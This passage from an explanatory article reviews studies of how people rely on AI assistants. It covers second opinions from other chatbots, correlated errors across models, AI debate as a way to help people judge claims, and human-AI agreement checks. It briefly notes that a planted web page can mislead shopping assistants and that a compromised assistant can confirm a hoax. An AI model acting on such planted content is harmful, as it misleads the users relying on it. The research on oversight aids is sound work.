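A second assistant could catch errors that the user would miss, but the same experiment found no clear evidence of this. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the difference was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the association with accuracy was small and not significant. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions that chatbots often get wrong, so the second AI may well have repeated the mistake. Participants also chose when to consult other tools, so these results can't establish cause and effect.

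Tsuchiya and Baba did control the number of AIs. Some participants saw predictions from three or five AIs, each correct 70% of the time. The AIs were simple statistical models, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Seeing predictions from three AIs instead of one improved accuracy by about 3 or 4 points in two of the three tasks, and five AIs gave no further benefit.

The table shows what people with three AIs did when most of the AIs disagreed with their first answer:

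| Prediction | Kept a right answer, AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer, one AI dissenting | Switched to the right answer, AIs unanimous | Switched to the right answer, one AI dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also much less likely to correct a wrong one. A second assistant therefore protects users only if it disagrees when the first is wrong. If it makes the same mistake, its agreement can leave users worse off.

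Asking the same chatbot again doesn't provide a second opinion. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who asked ChatGPT follow-up questions changed their answer in only three of 47 cases. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

### Why two assistants make the same mistake

Two assistants that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will both be wrong on only 1% of questions if their mistakes are unrelated, but on 10% if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second assistant adds nothing.

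Real assistants tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The three companies that make these models train them on much of the same internet text and with similar kinds of human feedback.

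*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one dataset of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A user who picks the two best assistants may therefore get opinions that are less independent than they expect.

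*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, even if the models have nothing else in common. Shared errors are therefore not necessarily caused by shared training. Whatever the cause, two assistants that fail on the same questions are a poor check on each other.

Two shopping assistants may even run on the same company's model, and a planted web page can mislead both.

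### Setting two AIs against each other

Another approach is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each AI can strengthen its case by pointing out flaws in the other's, so the person should hear objections that a single assistant would leave out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 participants started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, and accuracy among people who read the debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group could question a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from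 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate may help less than the 16-point gain suggests. That group happened to start well below the others, so it had more room to improve. In two other groups that read debates, accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. The difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could also be due to chance.

The results suggest that two AIs can be useful to each other without different training, provided somebody assigns them opposite sides. But Carro and colleagues also made sure that one side was always right. A shop could have two AIs debate which of two sponsored kettles to buy and never mention a better one.

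### The price of catching more mistakes

Some designs reduce overreliance only by making people more reluctant to accept any answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people got advice that carried a disclaimer, had its uncertain words highlighted, or only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally didn't make people better at deciding when to follow the advice.

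The results from Irons and colleagues can show how much a general reluctance to accept an AI's answers reduces accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and people respond to it as they did in that experiment. Out of 1,000 answers, people with the explanation would accept about 30 wrong ones and reject 18 right ones. People with the passages would accept only 10 wrong ones but reject 151 right ones, so their overall accuracy would be about 84%, compared with about 95% for people with the explanation.

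On these figures, showing the passages is the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is easily true of a suspicious investment, but not of most trivia. People would probably reject fewer right answers once they noticed how reliable the AI was, which would strengthen the case for showing the passages.

People already fail to use much of the good help they get. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial with 1,298 people in which chatbots working alone identified relevant medical conditions in as many as 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Making the answers harder to accept could lead people to use even less of that help.

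Checking is also unpopular. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the full article caught far more errors, but people found it more work than the other options and rated the AI explanation more useful. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to offer the explanation.

Second opinions may have fewer drawbacks if people ask for them selectively. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who could request another person's opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. This worked only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. The researchers suspect that people asked more often when the AI was wrong, which would make requests a useful sign of doubt.

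Another option is to have a person and an AI judge each item separately, so that the user doesn't have to judge the AI's advice. Berger (2026) describes this method in *Beyond AI advice*. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person decides. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets tested, including some on misinformation. Berger attributes the difference to people's difficulty in telling good advice from bad.

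The method needs a second person only when the user and the assistant disagree, which makes it practical for a newsroom or a bank's fraud team. It offers less protection to someone who already half believes a hoax and asks a compromised assistant about it, because the two would agree and nobody else would check.
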